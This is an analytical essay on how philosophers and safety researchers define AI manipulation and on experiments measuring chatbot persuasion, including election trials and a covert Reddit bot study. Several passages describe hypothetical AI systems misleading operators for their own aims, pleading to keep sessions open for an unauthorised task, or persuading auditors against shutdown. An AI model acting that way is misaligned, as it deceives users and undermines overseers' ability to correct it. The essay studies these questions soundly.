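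Benn and Lazar accept that automated influence can seriously manipulate individuals, such as people whose feeds have drastically changed their view of the world. But they think personalised advertising is not much more effective than other advertising, and they doubt that being nudged into spending a little too much is a grave wrong. Amazon's Prime badge, which draws shoppers towards certain products, may well help each shopper who follows it, but the purchases together concentrate retail in one company and can put its competitors out of business. Benn and Lazar also think that the worst manipulation online comes from other people, and that feeds trained for engagement lead users to those people. Even failed attempts at influence can damage democracy if citizens come to believe that someone is controlling their opponents' opinions.

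*Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a later philosophy paper, similarly rejects the popular argument that people have little or no control over how automated systems influence them, citing evidence on targeted advertising and attention. It locates the harm in what happens to people's values.

Benn and Lazar wrote before conversational systems were widespread, and their low estimate of individual effects comes mostly from research on targeted advertising. Luguri and Strahilevitz's screens, which more than doubled sign-ups, and the investment conversations in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments had much larger effects. The claim that automated influence does little to each person may therefore hold for advertisements but not for chatbots. The point about the Prime badge doesn't depend on that estimate, because power becomes concentrated in that case even if nobody is manipulated.

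Marcello Ienca also narrows the word in *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023), but by definition. He requires manipulation to be intentional, to have an outcome that favours one side over the other, to lack transparency, and to violate the target's autonomy. He defines "digital manipulation" as influence through digital technology that someone has intentionally designed to bypass reason and produce such an unequal outcome. A company that targets insecure teenagers would qualify. A feed that learned to exploit them by accident apparently would not, and neither would an agent that misled its operator in pursuit of an aim nobody gave it.

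Under Ienca's definition, ethicists could thus keep using the word "manipulation", but it would no longer apply to most of what worries safety researchers. This isn't enough to show that the harms differ, since a teenager may suffer just as much from a tactic that nobody designed. Ienca concludes that manipulation through AI is not different in kind from manipulation between people, though it may be more likely to get past people's defences.

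Benn and Lazar describe a different harm from the one safety researchers fear. If developers found a way to make AI systems pursue only the aims their companies gave them, goal-directed manipulation would disappear, because no system would mislead an operator to protect a goal of its own. But the harm Benn and Lazar describe could get worse, because companies would have a more dependable way to influence the public. Lazar (2024), in a later chapter on people's growing subjection to power exercised through automated systems, opens with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that a powerful tool can seem to take charge when the real trouble is that people have failed to exercise any will over it.

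Safety researchers fear that people will lose control of AI systems, while Benn and Lazar fear that a handful of people will use those systems to control everyone else. Manipulation can lead to either outcome, but so can other causes. A software flaw that lets an agent escape can lead to the first, and a badge that saves shoppers time can lead to the second. Measures against one harm can also worsen the other. Benn and Lazar see no easy solution, because the obvious remedy for uncontrolled influence is a central authority with power over the platforms, and they don't trust technology companies or national governments with that much power.

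## Whether manipulation requires intention or concealment

Ienca's definition of manipulation excludes a feed that learned to exploit insecure teenagers without anyone intending it, while El-Sayed and colleagues' definition probably includes it. The two sides could agree on every fact about the feed and still disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. There is a similar dispute about whether the influence has to be hidden.

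### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions in their paper on characterising manipulation and sorted the differences along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each is hard to measure in an AI system.

Definitions of manipulation by people often require the manipulator to benefit, which is something like requiring an incentive. Whether an AI system has an incentive to change people depends partly on its power. A system that can change people easily usually has something to gain from trying, while one whose output barely affects anyone does not.

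An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, so Carroll and colleagues add intent. They say a system has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This criterion distinguishes systematic behaviour from flukes and doesn't depend on what the designers intended.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change them. A viewer may know that a company trains its feed for engagement without knowing that the feed has learned to show her sad videos late at night. Researchers could ask people whether they noticed any influence, but people can be wrong about how a system works, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Designers don't fully understand these models either. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand a system instead, since people who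 know how it works are harder to influence covertly.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline, with the difficulties that Farquhar and colleagues met, and a decision about which changes in a person's beliefs are bad. A cautious rule that treats all intentional influence as manipulative would avoid that decision, but it would also cover software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. That software exists to change what the pupil believes and would be useless if it didn't. Carroll and colleagues think the cautious rule is easier to justify where the stakes are high, because missing a real case then does more harm.

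### Testing a machine for intent

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for intent that doesn't depend on consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been certain to happen anyway.

For example, the two-clip video app opens with outrage because that earns 1.1 expected clicks, against 1.0 for showing news twice. If the user were going to end up just as agitated whichever clip came first, opening with news would earn 0.5 expected clicks from the first clip and 0.7 from the second. That total of 1.2 is higher, so the app would open with news. The app therefore shows outrage in order to agitate the user.

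A second app ignores mood and shows outrage posts because calm users click on them more than on news. It also agitates half its users, but it would show the same content whatever happened to their mood afterwards, so the agitation is a side effect. Users of the two apps could have the same experience.

Hal Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, drew on criminal law for a different test. A system intends a result through an action if it meets four conditions:

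- The system had alternative actions.
- It can observe when the result occurs.
- It foresees that the action will cause the result.
- The result benefits the system.

The two-clip app had news it could have shown, it can detect from clicks whether a user is agitated, and agitation leads to more clicks. It is doubtful whether the app meets the foresight condition. If it learned by trial and error, it may have only an estimate that opening with outrage leads to more clicks, and no prediction about anybody's mood. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test has the same problem, because it depends on what the agent expects its actions to cause.

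Researchers could try to find out whether a model intends to manipulate by examining its internals or, if it is a language model, by asking it. Its answers may be unreliable, since in experiments by Williams and colleagues a chatbot's written reasoning nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a way to identify agents from their behaviour. They describe an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter can therefore change how the world responds and watch what the system does. Carroll and colleagues suggest using this method to measure intent. If a system changes its tactics in a way that maintains its influence over people, that influence looks planned.

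### The "as if" definition

Carroll and colleagues propose that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly.

The definition includes "as if" to cover an odd hypothetical case, an untrained neural network whose random starting values happen to make it change people's beliefs reliably and in secret. The network has no training objective and so no incentive, but it behaves just as it would if it had one. The phrase also helps outsiders, who often don't know how a company trained its system.

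Carroll and colleagues count a recommender that looks up its answers in a table as manipulative if it covertly influences all its users across many situations. They think a similar table that covertly influences one person in one situation, and otherwise behaves randomly, probably doesn't count. They would call it attempted manipulation if a system based its plans on a weakness people don't have.

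Carroll and colleagues require manipulation to be covert but not harmful, so their definition covers some influences that do people good, including some nudges. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it and is influenced without agreeing. This classification has the same problem as Susser and colleagues' account, because a coworker who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic is neither persuading her in any respectable sense nor forcing her.

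The "as if" clause is also technically weak because any behaviour is consistent with pursuing some objective. For any behaviour *x*, one can define an objective *f* with *f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*y*) = 0 for every other behaviour *y*, and a system that does *x* then pursues *f* perfectly. A chatbot that once told a user to stay up late would count as pursuing the objective of telling that user to stay up late that evening.

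Carroll and colleagues suggest attributing an objective to a system only if it describes the system's behaviour compactly. If a chatbot pleads with thousands of users in different words whenever they are about to leave, "keep people talking" is far shorter than a list of everything it said. For a single odd remark, stating an objective takes about as many words as describing the remark, so the objective explains nothing. The rule is sensible, but it makes manipulation a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide how compact the description must be.

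A system may also represent the world in concepts that people don't share. It could influence a part of a person's mental state that psychology has no name for, and an auditor looking for plans about moods or beliefs would find none.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, if they are pursuing an aim and are reckless about how they reach it. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, bases his account of manipulation on a similar idea.

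Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, first argues that manipulation need not be concealed. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make the house smell homely, and many people would call this manipulation even if the buyers know why. The same goes for a subscription that is deliberately tiring to cancel. He also objects on moral grounds. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, and regulators may wrongly conclude that they should train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them.

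He also finds problems with defining manipulation as trickery, as Noggle does. A website owner may use software that tests several page designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That design may contain a dark pattern that the owner never looked at, so the owner didn't intend to trick anybody. And if an AI system is the source of the influence, there may be no intention at all.

On Klenk's account, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective and isn't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the other person. A fraudster who poses as someone's child in a text message may want to deceive the parent, but he is a manipulator because he will use whatever works. A website owner is a manipulator if software chose the site's design because it increased sales. Klenk says the account can also apply to a system's function, without reference to a mind. A "watch next" button is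 manipulative if it exists to keep people watching and not to tell them why a video is worth their time.

Influence that works purely by accident doesn't count as manipulation, and the wording of a message isn't enough to show whether it is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why the speaker says it. This challenges El-Sayed and colleagues, who hoped to judge a chatbot's output without knowing its source, and the automatic counts of manipulative cues in the Google DeepMind experiments. Those counts may still work as a rough screen, but on Klenk's view they can't identify manipulation by themselves.

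The account probably covers too much. Klenk rejects looser definitions because they would condemn dressing up for a job interview, but his own seems to have the same problem. Most applicants wear a suit because it works, and few are trying to reveal a reason to hire them. Klenk also acknowledges that his account risks classifying every generative AI system as manipulative, because such systems produce plausible text without regard to whether it is true. He suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. That would need a reliable account of good reasons, which he leaves to further work.

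The 2022 chapter "Manipulative Machines", by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, also takes up the question of machines without intentions. In safety research, Kenton and colleagues avoided the question of intent when they defined manipulation by language models. They counted influence that bypasses reason, tricks people or puts pressure on them, because they thought a broader definition makes for safer systems. They conceded that theirs might be too broad. Klenk agrees, and argues that designers would face too many requirements and lose sight of what they were trying to prevent.

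Ethicists who accuse somebody of manipulation have good reason to want a narrow definition. Including a few innocent cases is less of a problem for safety researchers who use the term to decide what to test for.

### Whether there is a line to draw

Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to build a machine that reliably avoids it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will.

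Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. People trace the press back to what Bob wanted and say that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. If Ahmed had pressed the button for his own reasons, they would trace it back only to Ahmed. Byrnes says that this treats a person's will as uncaused. But Ahmed's wants also have causes, such as his surroundings and the hormone that makes him hungry. The better an observer can predict Ahmed, the less sense it makes to say that any decision began with him.

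Byrnes adds that people choose the word partly by whether they approve, saying "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. People who become good at changing others' desires seldom see themselves as manipulators, and tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership. He expects that an AI system with a rule against manipulation could do the same, and class everything it says as helpful advice. Klenk raises a similar possibility, that a chatbot could persuade its users that covert influence is legitimate. He says that nobody should then rewrite the definition of manipulation to match the users' new view.

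Several commenters on the post thought that Byrnes had given up too much. One described the case of the button without mentioning free will, saying that Bob says something false, which predictably leads Ahmed to a false belief, and Ahmed acts on it in a way that serves Bob's preferences. This account works well for deception but less well when the influence changes what Ahmed wants, because he may then have no false belief to point to. Another said that there are clear cases, and that influence people consent to is guidance or therapy. A third replied that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

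A blurred boundary is a smaller problem for ethicists than for Byrnes. Sunstein accepts that some cases will be borderline, and a court can decide those one at a time. But a capable system that looks for ways to reach its goal will tend to find cases that a vague rule doesn't cover. Byrnes is writing about future systems with motives loosely modelled on those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. The obvious approach for language models is to train them on human judgements of which conversations are acceptable. Byrnes considers this for the systems he describes, but worries that a system could gradually change those judgements.

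### Two attempted repairs

One way to avoid defining manipulation is to penalise a system for changing what a person wants, whether the change is good or bad. Max Harms proposed this in 2024 as a stopgap. The method compares the person's values with what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms admits that it would discourage a system from even discussing the history of philosophy.

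Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in what people want for its own sake. A system could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes a plan, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the objection, though he still has no idea how to train the kind of system he studies to make this distinction.

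Harms's reply exempts ordinary information from the penalty, but not moral argument. Someone who learns how farmers keep pigs, and cares more about the pigs afterwards, may be glad to have found out. The penalty would treat that person the same as someone a system had talked into not caring about anything.

Byrnes discusses judging a change in a person against what that person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Counsel would move people towards that conclusion, and manipulation would move them away from it. He thinks the idea is worth considering, but he doesn't know whether such reflection has a definite result or how to train a system to respect it.

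The other fix is to build a system that gives people relevant information and has no preference about what they conclude. Any change of mind would then come from the information itself, not from selecting information to produce that change. Byrnes says this fits people's intuitions well, but he thinks it fails because the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover and explain unfamiliar truths, especially about AI safety. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another route, which means caring what the listener ends up believing. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, a system that explains well can't be neutral about what people end up wanting either.

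One commenter suggested a compromise: the system tries to make sure that people fully understand the evidence and arguments but doesn't try to influence their verdict. If they understand an argument and still dismiss it, the system stops. This is very close to Klenk's aim of revealing reasons, although Klenk was writing about the design of commercial AI products and the commenter about superhuman machines. The compromise leaves the system free to choose which arguments to explain, so it would also need a rule for choosing them.

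Another commenter proposed judging manipulation by whether the outcome depends on the listener. On this view, a system that leads everybody to want a world full of pink ponies, whatever they liked at the start, is manipulating them, whereas a good adviser's clients end up wanting different things. Researchers could test this by running the same system with many different people. But a good maths teacher also brings every pupil to the same answer, and the commenter accepts that helpful advice will sometimes make people converge.

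### The goodbye again

The chatbot's plea at bedtime could come from a designer's script, a reward for long chats, an assistant that needs the user logged in to finish an unauthorised task, or a fraudster. The table below applies four accounts of manipulation to each case. The verdicts are inferred from the definitions in those accounts, because none of the philosophers or researchers has judged this example.

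| Source of the plea | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Carelessness (Klenk) | "As if" (Carroll and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's script | Yes, if users don't realise why the line is there | Yes, because the designer knows the chatbot isn't lonely | Yes | Unclear, because one fixed line shows little sign of planning |
| Reward for long chats | No, unless the company expected such pleas and hid them | No, because nobody set out to mislead | Yes | Yes, if the pleas adapt to keep people talking |
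| Assistant's unauthorised task | Only if a system can intend and hide something | Only if a system can set out to mislead | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot adapts its pleas |

Only Klenk's account gives the same answer in every row for the same reason. In each case, something selected the plea because it keeps the user online, not because it gives her a good reason to stay. A lonely friend who said so would be revealing a reason, but here the plea mentions loneliness because doing so works. Someone who accepts Klenk's account can say that ethicists and safety researchers object to one kind of conduct, but they also have to accept a definition that may count wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation.

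The accounts of Susser and colleagues and of Noggle divide the cases by whether a person planned the influence. They count the designer and the fraudster as manipulators, but they are hard to apply to the two cases that worry safety researchers most. Carroll and colleagues' definition, by contrast, applies most clearly to the assistant with its own task and least clearly to the script. Carroll and colleagues deliberately set aside manipulation that designers carry out with AI. A company's script could still be manipulative, with the company as the manipulator.

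### What a measurement of intent would change

Experiments could change some of these verdicts. Researchers could tell the assistant with the unauthorised task that the session will stay open after the user leaves. If it then stops pleading, it was pleading to keep the session open, and it passes Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intent. For the chatbot trained on long conversations, they could use Kenton and colleagues' approach and continue its training with simulated users who leave sooner when it pleads. If the chatbot drops the pleas and starts telling stories with cliffhangers, it has changed tactics in response to the reward, which a scripted line would not do.

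Positive results would matter most to people who think manipulation requires intention. If those people accept this functional kind of intent, and the system also conceals its aim, the doubtful cells in the hidden-influence column change to yes. Changing the faulty-state column would also require evidence that the system selected the plea because it produces a false belief or misplaced guilt. With both kinds of evidence, the four cases would look like the same harm even on the older accounts. These experiments will not persuade people who think only a conscious being can intend something, and for them the cases will remain divided.

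A chatbot may instead plead simply because people in its training text say such things when a friend leaves. It would then keep pleading even when the session was sure to stay open, and the influence wouldn't be aimed at anything. Klenk excludes purely accidental influence, so he would no longer call the chatbot manipulative. He could still condemn the company if it noticed that the pleas kept people online and left them in for that reason. Carroll and colleagues might still call the chatbot manipulative if the pleas reliably prolonged conversations in many different situations, because their definition doesn't require an actual incentive.

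## What experiments on AI persuasion show

The largest experiments on AI influence measure how far people's opinions move after a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. They don't test for intent. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement, such as a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, and everyone gives a second rating. If the persuasion group ends up at 58 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 points. That average doesn't show whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot, or whether anyone had good reasons to move.

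Early results were mixed. A 2023 meta-analysis found AI no more persuasive than humans on average, while Anthropic reported in 2024 that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies still showed AI to be more persuasive than humans and others less, and that the context of each study explained much of the difference.

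### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared 19 language models across 707 British political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults from the survey site Prolific. Participants had to complete only two turns of conversation to be paid, but the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

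Conversations with AI persuaded people more than messages written by AI. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.5.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added about 1.6 points. A model with 100 times the compute of the leading models of 2025 would therefore gain about 3.2 points on an effect of 10.6. Later training by developers could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, of about the same size and less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

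To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers also used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models. The effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only about 0.6 points.

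Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology, moral reframing (tying a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening at length and exchanging personal stories), did worse than the plain instruction.

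### What personal data added

Calo and Yeung worried that companies would find out what sways each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments. They put each participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with nine demographic and political facts about each participant, and built a reward model that used all of this information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

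Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories on which people differ little in what persuades them, in which case targeting would make messages little more persuasive. The result is far less alarming than Yeung's account of hypernudges would lead readers to expect.

The comparison, however, measures only what extra data adds to a conversation that is already responsive, because a chatbot without personal data could still read everything the participant typed and adapt its next reply. The data covered opinions and demographics, but not when a person was lonely or short of money. Other researchers have found larger effects. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that messages a language model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the two research teams may have meant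 different things by personalisation.

### Trials with voters

Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade people about elections in a *Nature* study published in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

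*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that support for the candidate a chatbot favoured rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. That candidate's opponents moved furthest. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). About a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

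Effects were larger elsewhere. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland shifted by up to 10 points, and conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported changing their voting intention (quoted in News Central's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point.

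### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Political opinions can't be marked right or wrong, so these trials can't show whether people moved towards the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. In their first experiment, which involved 1,242 people, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

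| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People who worked alone got 70% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than the human persuaders did when arguing for the truth and lowered it more when arguing against it.

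On their own, quiz takers would have got about 30 answers in 100 wrong. Claude's honest arguments corrected about 12 of those (41%), and its dishonest arguments spoiled about 15 of the other 70 (22%). For human persuaders, the rates were 26% and 11%. These rates assume that honest arguments never spoiled a right answer and dishonest ones never corrected a wrong one. If so, Claude was about twice as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one, so people's judgement gave them some protection.

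Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. The lead fell by about one point with each question, which would leave it at about four points by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's bad arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop after a human's bad argument.

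In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 showed no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was better at misleading people.

### Debate champions and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary participants who could earn a bonus. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues sought more skilled persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, six leading models and several kinds of human persuader argued for positions on ten UK policy issues. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

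| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 leading performers from a persuasion tournament | Four rounds against other Prolific workers | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
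| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average.

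A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and their persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

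Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects on donations were also gone after about four and a half months. In the 2025 trials, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

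### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web access to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 conversations. The model rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a smaller set.

Methods that made a chatbot more persuasive often made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The same version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Training with the reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by about two percentage points.

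The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and by about 26 among people who initially disagreed. With this combination, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, of which about 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

But models can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Among open models given the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations improved their accuracy by almost five percentage points without changing their persuasiveness. The trade-off therefore depends on the method, so developers have some control over it.

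Lin and colleagues found that, across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

### Whether the facts did the work

A sceptic can read these results as reassuring evidence that the trials measured rational persuasion, and that people changed their minds because they had learned something. The most persuasive chatbots were those that supplied facts, while psychological techniques did worse and personal data hardly helped. Participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

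Critics reply that the chatbots' facts were often wrong, and that some of the methods that made them most persuasive also made them less accurate. But when researchers in one experiment told a large open model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The falsehoods may be a by-product of the number of claims, since a model that keeps producing claims eventually runs short of accurate ones.

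This counters the charge that chatbots persuade by lying, but it doesn't establish that people scrutinised the evidence, as rational persuasion requires. In the 2026 trials, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or one every 23 seconds, and participants also had to read and write messages in that time. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

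Resolving the disagreement depends on knowing why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight to the case, as it would for a careful juror. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without examining them. Only the last explanation clearly involves bypassing people's reasoning.

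One piece of evidence slightly favours the sceptic. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster than carefully considered ones, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. This is a weak test, because little of either effect remained.

The quiz results also only partly support the sceptic. People rejected some of Claude's bad arguments, but they accepted enough of them to turn about one right answer in five into a wrong one.

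On Klenk's account, whether these chatbots manipulate people would depend on how their replies are selected. A chatbot with simple instructions to supply evidence might count as revealing reasons. One that uses a reward model to pick whichever of 12 replies will shift opinion most would count as manipulative, even when that reply is true.

### Who controls the persuader

Ethicists also care about who is doing the persuading. Vargiu and Nai ask in their commentary who controls AI's capacity to persuade, and want companies to disclose what they trained their models to achieve. A voter can in principle check whether a claim is true, but she can't tell from the conversation that it was selected using a reward model.

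The trials suggest two dangers. If persuasion depends on the best models and on costly training, it will strengthen governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had equal access, the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. But the 2025 experiments also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as GPT-4o, and a rule that binds only the big developers would not cover it.

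### The experiment on Reddit

Participants in these trials had agreed to take part in research, but University of Zurich researchers did not ask for consent when they tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The Decoder reports that their bots posted 1,783 comments under false identities over four months. A moderator quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) said that the bots had falsely claimed to be a black man and a survivor of sexual assault. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent.

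In a draft of their findings, the researchers claimed that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. The most successful version adapted its comments to each user's characteristics and succeeded 18% of the time. This is possible evidence for personalisation, but it is hard to weigh against the controlled trials because the researchers decided not to publish, so nobody outside the team can properly check the comparison.

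The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks (The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*). The university told a reporter that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to tell them about even small risks (Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, 2025).

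The researchers had a serious reason for secrecy, because announcing the bots would have kept them from learning whether AI could persuade people who weren't expecting it. As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. That method can compare the quality of arguments, but it can't show whether a community would notice the bots.

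Forum members had, in a sense, agreed to let strangers change their minds. But they assumed that a commenter who described an assault had lived through one. On Susser and colleagues' account, this makes the false identity a hidden influence even if every argument was sound, so an identical comment could be acceptable in a trial and manipulative on the forum. Its effect on readers' opinions might be the same in both places, in which case measuring persuasiveness alone would not distinguish them.

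### A trend without a threshold

The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in both the 2025 and 2026 trials, studies persuasion because AI might influence what people think and do. Safety researchers want to know how fast that ability is growing and at what point it becomes dangerous.

AI models are becoming more persuasive. Persuasiveness rises slowly with training compute, but later training can raise it quickly, and by 2026 models had become more persuasive than every group of humans that researchers tested. The trend is hard to measure because the 2025 and 2026 experiments used different issues, instructions and control groups, so their results can't be compared directly.

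Leading models have been more persuasive than the best humans in text conversations with strangers, which might seem a natural threshold. But the restricted AI only matched the coached debaters, so the advantage seems to lie in producing text quickly. That is weak evidence about whether a system could persuade an engineer who has a day to think and can check the logs.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that worries safety researchers most, that a misaligned system could persuade the people who audit it. Their most relevant result is that 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. An operator deciding whether to shut down a system differs from these participants in almost every way that matters. She has a duty to be suspicious and can consult colleagues. The trials also weren't designed to measure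 how often an argument alarms the person it is meant to persuade.

A threshold that matters for safety would therefore have to be based on a consequence, such as how often a system gets a trained operator to approve something unsafe. Developers disagree about whether persuasion needs a threshold, and in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its main safety framework.

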